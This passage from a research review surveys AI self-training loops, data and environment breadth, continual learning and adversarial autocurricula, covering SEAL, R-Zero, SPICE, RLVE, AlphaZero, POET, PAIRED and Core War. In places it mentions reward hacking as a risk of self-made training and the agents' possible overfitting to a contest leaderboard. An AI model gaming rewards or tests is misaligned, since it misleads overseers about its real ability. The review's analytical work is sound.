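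Training on the passage alone barely helped, raising the share of questions the model answered correctly from 32.7% to 33.5%. Using statements the model wrote before any practice raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model reached 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it got using statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Further rounds added little.

In a second experiment, the self-edit was a set of instructions for the training run, such as how fast to learn and whether to rotate or flip the example puzzles to make more of them. The share of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because they knew a good set of instructions could solve them. The best human-designed instructions solved all eight.

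SEAL comes closer than the other two designs to improving how it improves, because it learns to prepare its own next weight update. It still depends on people for the verifier, since each passage came with human-written questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions too, which would remove that dependence but bring back R-Zero's difficulty with unchecked answers.

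### Why the loop runs down

Self-training can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Suppose a model answers 30 out of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts 27 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are right, and the model learns something from training on them. If the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the accepted answers are still 30% right, and the model learns nothing from the selection.

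Running a program maintains this gap regardless of the model's ability. A vote doesn't, because its accuracy depends on the same abilities that produce the answers. The vote adds little when the model can already answer reliably, and it is often wrong when the model can't.

But wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. In R-Zero's second round, a model with 0.6 billion weights got worse with 53% of its labels correct, while one with 4 billion improved with 56% correct. Huang and colleagues found no level of label accuracy at which models always began to decline.

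Tasks that are too hard cause a different problem. R-Zero, like many current systems, uses a training method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out what follows from its formula. An attempt with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

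where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two attempts in eight are right, the right ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so training makes the former likelier and the latter rarer. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the task teaches nothing. The tasks that would most extend the model's abilities are the ones from which it cannot learn.

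A self-training loop can also run short of varied questions. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's penalty for similar questions, its mathematics score fell by about three points. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) list "curriculum collapse" among the main risks of self-made training, along with reward hacking, drifting feedback and faulty practice environments. They also warn that the model, the task-writer and the judge may adapt to one another while scores on independent tests stagnate or fall.

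Finally, new training can overwrite old. Zweiger and colleagues had SEAL update its weights on one passage after another. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell as the updates accumulated, although some of what it had learned remained. SEAL's training did not reward retention, and adding such a reward might help. But forgetting matters for any system meant to keep changing its own weights.

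### Model collapse

Huang and colleagues suggest that part of R-Zero's decline may be model collapse, the gradual decay of models that train on the output of earlier models, though they did not test this directly. Suppose a model learns only how often each word occurs, and one word in a thousand in the original text is "quay". The model generates a thousand words, and the next model learns from those alone. The chance that "quay" never appears is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, the second model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can get it back. Rare things vanish first, and the output becomes steadily more uniform.

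The example assumes that each generation's data replaces the last. If the original text stays in the training set, "quay" can never disappear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations when generated data replaces the old data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value when generated data is added to the old. They found the same pattern in small language models.

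This is a good reply to the claim that AI-generated data must ruin the models that train on it, but it only puts an upper limit on the damage and does not show that the models improve. To improve, they also need a verifier that picks out the good data, or something new from outside the loop. R-Zero offers some evidence that generated and human data work well together. When Huang and colleagues trained its models further on human-labelled problems, the models scored 2.35 points higher than a model trained on those problems alone.

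### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

In all these loops, people wrote the training recipe. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) also gave that job to AI agents. The agents tuned Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters (weights), for a public logic-puzzle contest.

Each round used eight identical agents. One reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data. Another agent read a summary of the results and rewrote the search instructions for the next round. Every round started from the same human-checked model and code. In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's half-finished work, and so much unmeasured variation accumulated that comparisons became useless.

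Over four rounds, the contest score rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86, while the internal test score went from 0.79 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.89. The best human entry scored 0.87 in the contest, and the system stood eighth among roughly 4,000. The jump in the internal score in round 3 came largely from extra training on equation puzzles, where the model had looked weakest, and this training hardly moved the contest score. For round 4, the agent in charge stopped asking for higher internal scores and asked for changes that should carry over to the contest, even if the internal score fell.

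Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery, because the system detected that its own measure had become misleading. That is partly fair, but people had already given the agent in charge permanent rules to rank the contest score above the internal one and to watch the gap between them. Shi and colleagues also call the contest score "held-out", yet the system checked it every round and used it to guide its choices, so some of the last few hundredths of gain may come from overfitting to the leaderboard.

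The result shows AI agents doing several weeks of expert tuning at close to the best human level, but only on one task and in one run that nobody has repeated. It provides little evidence about whether gains compound, because the tuned model did none of the tuning, and only written instructions and notes passed from one round to the next. The gains per round were 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

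Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Pass@256 can therefore detect abilities that a single attempt would nearly always miss.

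Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has risen from about 26% to 45%, but its average chance of solving one at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) has fallen from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that real models often behave somewhat like this. The trained model does better with one attempt, but the base model catches up or overtakes it with many. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this reversal "pass@k inversion" and argues that ordinary training can destroy solutions the base model already had.

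The most detailed recent evidence for latent ability comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning, which raised its pass@1 on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the untrained model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next token (a word or part of one) differed. These insertions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, recovered 35% on its own.

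The hybrid also kept more variety. Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of them, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

So most of the mathematics was already in the base model, but something in that 4% was new. When the researchers inserted the base model's own first choice at the same kinds of places, they got only 14.7%, and making the base model more decisive overall did not help on these problems. Each insertion also changes everything written after it, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. Knowing when to stop and check one's work is arguably an ability too, even if it takes few words.

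However, Cai and colleagues report that training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each practice problem to find the limit of a model's ability. Then they gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

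Pass@256 is a rough measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Some of what looks like latent ability in base models may therefore be luck. Cai and colleagues note that studies which judge the reasoning as well as the answer report more favorable results for reinforcement learning.

The two results are compatible. Ordinary reinforcement learning can only strengthen a solution that the model produces at least once. It should therefore bring quick gains while the model has many half-reliable skills to improve, and smaller gains later, much as R-Zero's rounds did. Cai and colleagues got past that limit by using solutions from outside the model. Such solutions can come from a teacher or from documents. SPICE, a later self-training system, draws its questions from a large collection of documents.

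## Does access to more data and more environments speed up self-improvement?

A self-training loop can run short of trustworthy answers and of new kinds of question, and wider access might supply both. Access can mean at least four things:

- documents, which let a system read text it did not write
- training tasks, which give it more kinds of problem to practise on
- tools, such as a search engine or a program that operates other programs
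- live systems, such as the internet or a company's network, where actions have real effects and nobody can reset the world after a mistake.

Researchers have varied documents and tasks in controlled experiments. *ToolVerse* (2026) comes close to varying tools, because it changes the number of practice environments, each with about twelve tools, but that is not the same as giving two copies of one system different tools. Recent tests of learning on the job use simulated customers and prepared databases, which are imperfect substitutes for live systems. The catastrophic-risk claim depends heavily on live access, so evidence about documents and tasks supports it only indirectly.

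"More tasks" is ambiguous too. An environment is the setting in which an agent acts and gets feedback, such as a simulated shop with its own database and rules. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts tasks, environments and repeated attempts separately. An agent that makes 8 attempts at each of 100 tasks in each of 10 environments produces 8,000 records to learn from. An agent that makes 800 attempts at each of 10 tasks in a single environment produces the same number of records, but they are much less varied.

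### Self-play with a library

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave a self-training loop a library of 20,000 documents, half mathematical and half general. One model played two roles. As the Challenger, it read a passage and wrote a question and an answer taken from the passage. As the Reasoner, it answered the question without seeing the passage. In R-Zero, by contrast, both roles had the same knowledge and no outside source for the answers.

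The Reasoner makes eight attempts at each question and earns 1 for each correct answer. If p is the share of correct attempts and v = p(1 − p), the Challenger earns

exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02).

The value v peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. The Challenger therefore receives a reward of 1 if four of the eight attempts succeed, 0.82 if two do, 0.37 if one does, and 0.04 if all or none do. It receives a penalty of 0.1 for a badly formed question. Both roles share one set of weights, trained on both rewards.

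The questions became harder as training went on. An early Challenger used a passage about the scale of the solar system to generate a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later Challenger generated a question about how far away an alien star must be if the aliens' moon causes perfect eclipses. Answering it requires inferring that the moon and the star have the same ratio of diameter to distance.

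Liu and colleagues tested whether both roles were improving by freezing one and pairing it with later versions of the other. A Reasoner frozen at step 200 answered 55% of the questions from the step-200 Challenger, but only 35% of those from the last Challenger, at step 640. When they froze the Challenger at step 200 instead, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85% with later Reasoners. The second result is more informative, because a Challenger can lower the pass rate by asking about obscure facts or supplying wrong answers, as well as by asking deeper questions.

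Scores on outside tests also rose. The average across eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning went from 35.8 to 44.9 for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 43.0 to 48.7 for a model with 8 billion weights from the same family. For two models from another family, the average rose from 14.7 to 25.2 and from 20.5 to 32.4. Liu and colleagues also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models, and SPICE beat the better of the two by 2.2 to 4.2 points.

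### Documents or difficulty?

SPICE combines wider data with a demanding opponent, so either or both could explain its overall gain. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with further runs on the 4-billion-parameter model.

The average reached 40.7 without the documents and 43.9 with them, though the main results give 44.9 for the full system. The documents therefore seem to account for three or four points of a gain of about nine. But removing them takes away new facts, a varied supply of topics and answers from outside the model, all at once. R-Zero's decline suggests that the answers alone could matter a good deal. An experiment could isolate breadth by keeping the design and comparing, say, 200 documents with 20,000. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 throughout.

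To vary the difficulty of the questions, they kept the documents and changed the Challenger's reward. The average score was 43.6 with R-Zero's reward. It was 41.4, or 3.5 points below the full system, with a cruder rule that gave the same reward to any question that was neither trivial nor impossible. So the choice of reward mattered about as much as having the documents. The comparison also lists 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, but all eleven benchmark scores are identical to those of the complete Absolute Zero system, so this is probably not a separate experiment.

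Liu and colleagues also replaced the Challenger with a much larger model that read the same documents but did not learn. The average was 43.0, two points lower than with the weaker Challenger, which adapted its questions to the Reasoner, although a difference that small could be partly chance.

SPICE is good evidence that a self-training loop benefits from outside material and from tasks of well-chosen difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about whether a large collection of material is better than a small one.

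### How much variety is enough?

Earlier experiments varied the breadth of the training data directly. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem simple enough to have a known best solution. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. A small neural network was given up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output, and had to predict the output for new inputs. The output was the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus some noise. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different hidden lists in the training data, then tested the network on lists that were not in it.

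With up to about 64 lists, the network in effect picked the list from training that best fitted the examples. This is the best possible method for the training tasks but works poorly on new ones. With many more lists, the network behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone, even though memorising the lists would have scored better in training.

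Performance on new tasks improved gradually as the number of lists grew, but the effect of adding more examples of the same lists reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Just below that threshold, the extra examples pushed the network towards memorising the lists and away from the general method, while above it they improved performance on new tasks.

The threshold depends on the setup. It roughly doubled each time the lists doubled in length, and it was lower for a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 lists. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to count tasks in ordinary text. The experiment still shows that more data can help or harm the same learner, depending on how varied the data already are.

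*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) studied variety on a far larger scale. Its agent, AdA, acted in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task had a goal and some rules, often hidden. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two came close together. AdA had several trials at each task and had to discover the hidden rules by experiment.

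The team trained agents of the same size on a pool of 200 million tasks and on a pool of 25 billion. The larger pool led to higher scores on new tasks, especially those where the agent did worst, and it helped a large network more than a small one. The team suggests that large networks are more prone to overfit a small pool. The smaller pool was also less varied than its size suggests, because its tasks were combinations of 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games.

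AdA agents that practised on random tasks did much worse than agents whose training software picked tasks near the limit of their ability. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agents anything.

Even a pool of billions of tasks can leave out a simple skill if the process that generates them rarely requires it. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over repeated trials about as quickly as human players did. But it failed one task that humans could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in AdA's world.

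### More environments for language models

A later survey on language models, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes adding scenarios within one kind of environment from adding new kinds of environment. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that training on more scenarios of one kind does not generally prepare an agent for other kinds. An agent that practises thousands of tasks in one online shop can raise its score there by learning that shop's rules, without getting better at handling different rules. This argument is based on what the training optimises, so experiments are needed to show how much the difference matters.

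The cleanest experiment is in *RLVE*, by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), who built 400 small environments for training language models to reason. Each is a program that generates problems at a chosen level of difficulty and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, solving a Sudoku and finding an integral. They set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four models, with the same training setup, on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Every larger set included the smaller ones.

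All four models did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. Since a single environment can produce an unlimited number of problems, the improvement came from the greater variety of problems rather than their number.

RLVE also separates the effect of variety from that of difficulty, which SPICE could not do. In the adaptive version, an environment's problems become harder once the model solves 90% of the hardest current ones. Zeng and colleagues compared this with a fixed range of difficulty across the same 256 environments. The adaptive version did better for every model, even though the fixed range covered every level the adaptive one had reached. Variety and difficulty matched to the model each helped when the other was held constant.

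Zeng and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had almost stopped improving after its developers trained it on about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 hours of processor time, while more training on the original problems raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. Per hour, the new environments gave more than twenty times the gain. Some of that difference must be due to the adaptive difficulty. The original problems were also nearly exhausted, so the ratio would probably be smaller for a model that was still learning from its old data.

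For agents that use tools, adding training environments has a modest measured effect. *ToolVerse* increased the number of environments from 100 to 422, and the score on BFCL-v3, an outside test of tool use, rose from 35.0% to 37.5%, or about 1.2 points per doubling of environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents in 1,000 synthetic environments and found that the gain in percentage points shrank on harder tasks, where success depended more on the model's existing abilities.

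A count of environments may also overstate their variety. *Agent World Model* bases its claim of diversity on the range of topics covered and the absence of duplicate functions in the code. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that such measures mostly capture surface differences and may miss the variety of abilities a model learns. For example, booking systems for hotels and for dentists could share no code and still require the same skill.

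Generated worlds allow a check on memorisation. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained language models to search for answers in fictional worlds whose facts appear nowhere in the models' earlier training. Models from the Qwen2.5 family learned to make more searches for harder questions. They did the same in a new world with different facts and in one ten times larger, so they had learned how to search rather than memorised answers. However, the new worlds differed mainly in their facts and size, so this is weaker evidence of general ability than RLVE's held-out environments provide.

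In all these experiments, people ran the training, and in RLVE they also wrote all 400 environments by hand. Zeng and colleagues had tried having leading models write them, but found it hard to get clear questions and reliable checkers without human help. The results show that a learner benefits from breadth, but not that a self-improving system can find or build that breadth for itself.

### Do deployed models learn on the job?

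Wide access during use, unlike wide access during training, does not necessarily change a system. If its weights and scaffold are frozen and it keeps no record of its work, it will be the same after a million tasks as before the first.

A network with fixed weights can still adapt if it has a memory. AdA's weights did not change during its tests, but its memory lasted from one trial to the next, and it improved with more trials on over 80% of test tasks. Its memory was reset at the start of each new task. Many language-model agents similarly combine fixed weights with a store of notes or past conversations. In 2026, several research groups tested whether such agents improve with experience.

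*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

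Asawa and colleagues compared each system with a copy that started every problem afresh. They divided the improvement by the most that was possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with experience, so a system that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 out of a maximum of 1 has a gain of 25%. The best system in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work and no special memory, averaged 25.4%. Most of the purpose-built memory systems did worse, and the most expensive gained 8.6%. Stored experience often hurt performance because agents drew false general rules from a few cases or held on to outdated beliefs. No system learned much in the epidemiology problems.

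*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a case closer to self-improvement, because its agents did machine-learning research. Each agent worked through a series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes on each to build the best predictive model it could. One copy of the agent kept its files and conversation from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time.

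Experience gave all five agents an early lead. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies were ahead by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience. For each of the other four agents, including the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the experienced and fresh copies finished within a point of each other.

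Much of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of that first solution, no agent still had an advantage. Experience helped the agents start, but there was no sign that it made them better at improving a solution they already had. Similarly, the hyperagents that moved to mathematics grading progressed faster early on but reached almost the same final score.

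The series were short, though, and on the artificial problems four of the five agents had a larger lead in every later problem than in the first. Longer series might show more accumulation, but mistaken lessons might also do more damage over a longer series, since Qin and colleagues saw agents apply earlier lessons to problems those lessons did not fit.

Agents with a memory have improved much more when they received better feedback. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. The ordinary agent could search about 700 policy documents and did not improve from one attempt to the next. A second version learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a rule for future use. Its success rate over the four attempts was 1.6 times the ordinary agent's. A third version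 also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and its success rate was 2.6 times the ordinary agent's.

These figures overstate general learning because the tasks were repeated, and an agent that has seen the right actions for a task may only need to recall them. All three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. The comparison between versions is still useful, because every version had the same documents and only the versions that received feedback improved.

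Updating the weights during use might work better than keeping notes. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that stores a deployed agent's attempts and repeatedly retrains the model on them. Retraining carried over better to later situations and caused less forgetting than keeping the experience in the prompt. The result comes from a single adversarial task, and Asawa and colleagues tested no system of this type, so it is too early to say whether retraining would overcome the weaknesses they found.

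### Data without feedback, and data that interferes

The bank experiment illustrates a wider limit. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can't learn from a task it has generated unless something can evaluate the outcome. A system could read every legal document on the internet and write itself a million practice contracts, but it would gain nothing from the practice if no verifier could tell a sound contract from a faulty one.

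SPICE avoids this problem by asking questions whose answers are already in a document. This works for facts and calculations, so it extends self-training well beyond computer code. It does not help with questions that no document answers, and it does not check that the extracted answer is correct. RLVE's environments need a program that can check the result. No such program exists for creative writing or open-ended research, so Zeng and colleagues leave those for future work.

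A system that gains access to many new environments is also exposed to their faults, and the bad feedback these produce can be worse than none. In an automatically generated environment, a fault may make a task impossible. The agent then receives a low score for reasonable behaviour, and training makes that behaviour less likely. *Agent World Model* therefore treats errors in the environment separately from errors by the agent.

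Even sound data can slow improvement in a given subject, because a training run has a limited number of steps and those spent on one subject are not available for another. Liu and colleagues trained SPICE on each half of its library separately, with the same number of documents, and the specialist models did best in their own fields. The table gives averages of the individual benchmark scores they report.

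| Documents | Mathematics (7 tests) | General reasoning (4 tests) | All 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
| Mathematical only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture is best overall, and they report an average of 43.2 for the mathematical library. But the eleven scores they list for that library average 45.0, which is level with the mixture's average. The overall figure also depends on the choice of tests, since seven of the eleven are mathematical. Adding general documents lowered the model's mathematics score by about three points and raised its general reasoning score by about five, so whether the broader library produced the better system depends on what the system is for.

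## Does competition with an adversary speed up self-improvement?

An opponent that learns can keep giving a program harder problems. Suppose a chess program practises against a rival that always falls for the same trap. Once the program finds the trap, it wins every game and learns nothing more. A fixed set of tasks runs out in the same way. If the rival also learns, it soon avoids the trap, and the program has to find a better plan, which the rival must then answer. The problems get harder without anybody writing them, and researchers call such a sequence an autocurriculum. In SPICE, the Challenger's questions became harder as the Reasoner improved, which produced an autocurriculum for a language model.

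A rival of equal strength also makes it easier to start learning. Two beginners playing each other win about half their games each, so both get useful feedback, while a beginner who plays only grandmasters always loses and gets little.

Pressure could plausibly speed up learning in this way. But several of the best-known results lack a control, meaning a learner with the same computing power and no improving opponent.

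### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave a program called AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but no human games and no advice on strategy. It starts with a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network suggests moves and estimates the likely result. A search uses this output to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network suggested. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way, always using the latest weights for both. Training then shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates towards the actual result of the game.

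AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It overtook the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier Go program, in eight. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained version beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own.

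The training times are a little misleading because 5,000 specialised chips were generating practice games, so four hours of training used 20,000 chip-hours. The search also helped the network improve by giving it better moves to imitate. Silver and colleagues did not train a version against a fixed opponent, so their results don't show how much the improving opponent contributed. They also trained a separate network for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned in chess helped it in shogi.

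### Hide-and-seek

In board games, people have already worked out most of what there is to learn. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used a game of hide-and-seek to test whether competition would produce skills that weren't written into the rules. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. They earned 1 point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The only other incentive was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents earned nothing directly for touching a box or a ramp.

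Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together, locked them and sheltered inside.
3. After another 75 million, seekers moved a ramp to the shelter and jumped in.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders began by dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there.
5. After 380 million games in all, seekers pushed a box up to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
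6. Hiders locked every box before they built anything.

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth works because agents can push themselves along even when they are off the ground, and a box they are holding moves with them.

These abilities were clearly unplanned, but they don't show growth getting faster. The gaps between the first five strategies were roughly 25, 75, 10 and 270 million games. Baker and colleagues also think a seventh strategy is unlikely to emerge in this environment, because agents can do only so much with boxes and ramps.

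Competition alone was not enough, either. Fewer of the strategies appeared when the starting layouts varied less, and the agents never got as far as defending against ramps when each training update used too little data.

For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a curiosity reward, given for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it depended on everything the agents could observe. People would have to tell a curious agent which features of the world matter, whereas the hiders and seekers learned this by competing with each other.

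The skills proved hard to reuse. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both curious and untrained agents on three of five new tests in the same simulated world. Another test was to build a shelter around a post. Hiders had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games, yet the hide-and-seek agents learned this task slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. The researchers suspect that each skill was so entangled with the rest of the game that further training could not easily separate it.

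The 2019 agents needed so much trial and error largely because they started with no knowledge. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a similar game between one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained model that kept notes on what had worked. They learned to use tools in comparable ways without the long period of trial and error, though the model's pretraining text may have included descriptions of the 2019 strategies.

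### Changing the course as well as the runner

The game in hide-and-seek stayed the same while the opponent changed. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that a fixed game limits any contest, since no amount of practice playing Go against an opponent will produce a system that writes poetry. Their program, POET, therefore changes the task itself. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, starting with one untrained walker on a flat course.

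POET makes new courses by randomly altering old ones. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as a solution, and it favors courses unlike those it already has. Each walker trains on its own course. Periodically, POET tries every walker on the other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there.

In runs without these swaps, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. In one run with swaps, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved this walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The shuffling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

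Wang and colleagues also trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had invented and solved. The best scores in five attempts at each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle rather than risk the penalty for falling. In a stronger comparison, they trained walkers on a series of steadily harder courses leading to a target course, with as much training as POET had spent on the line of courses that led to it. These walkers often solved the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones.

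So the gain did not come from extra training on the same line of courses. But the comparison favours POET, because every target was a course POET had already solved, and its full run also spent compute on many side branches. POET is not really a contest either, since no part of it is rewarded when a walker falls. It is better evidence that changing tasks and sharing solutions help than that an adversary does.

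### Rewarding the task-setter for regret

POET relied on score limits that people had chosen by hand. A learned task-setter could find the right difficulty itself, but only with the right reward. If it is rewarded more the worse the learner does, it will build tasks that nobody can do. Random tasks avoid this problem but seldom have much structure; for example, blocks scattered at random on a grid hardly ever form a maze.

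Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed a reward based on regret, which is the best achievable score on a task minus the learner's score. Take three invented mazes:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
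| Winding corridor | 8 | 2 | 6 |

A task-setter rewarded for low scores would choose the sealed goal, while one rewarded for regret would choose the corridor, because a trivial or impossible maze produces no regret. Once the learner also scores 8 in the corridor, regret there falls to zero and the task-setter has to build a new maze.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero use difficulty-based rewards, which give nothing for a task that the learner always fails, whether or not anyone could solve it. Regret distinguishes the two cases, but calculating it requires knowing the best achievable score. PAIRED, a system by Dennis and colleagues, estimates that score with a second learner on the task-setter's side. Both learners try each maze several times, and the estimated regret is the second learner's best score minus the first learner's average. Quick solutions score higher, so the task-setter is rewarded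 most for the easiest maze that the second learner can solve and the first cannot. The first learner may be able to master such a maze soon.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of trials, learners whose task-setter was rewarded when they failed in 10%, and learners trained on random layouts in none. In a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Nobody had given the task-setter a definition of a maze, but its layouts had come to include corridors like those in the tests.

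Comparing the two trained task-setters is informative because both had an adversary. The adversary with the wrong reward was only slightly better than random layouts in Labyrinth and no better in the harder maze. But PAIRED also trains an additional learner, and it still failed most of these trials.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that the learner's largest possible regret on any task is as small as it can be once the learner cannot improve against the other two and they cannot improve against it, even by changing together. But training may never reach that point.

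### Programs that fight in Core War

Self-play is harder to arrange for language models than for board games. *SPADE* (2026) attributes this to sparse rewards and to playing in open-ended language instead of on a board. One solution is to let the model write the competitors.

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share one simulated memory. Each is designed to crash the others, for instance by overwriting their instructions, while it keeps running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify warriors. Each round is a search for a warrior that does well in a battle against the champions of all previous rounds, and the best one found joins the champions. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

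A warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of human-designed warriors on average. As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate single-round search against each of 294 human warriors. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the collection, but each one alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average, because its search had fitted it to one fixed opponent.

Over many rounds, warriors came to beat or tie a larger share of human-written warriors they had never faced, even when each new warrior was trained only against the previous champion. One of the best beat 80% of the human-written warriors. But more rounds also mean more search, and the experiment had no equally long search against one fixed opponent for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from competition. The programs improved, but the language model that wrote them did not.

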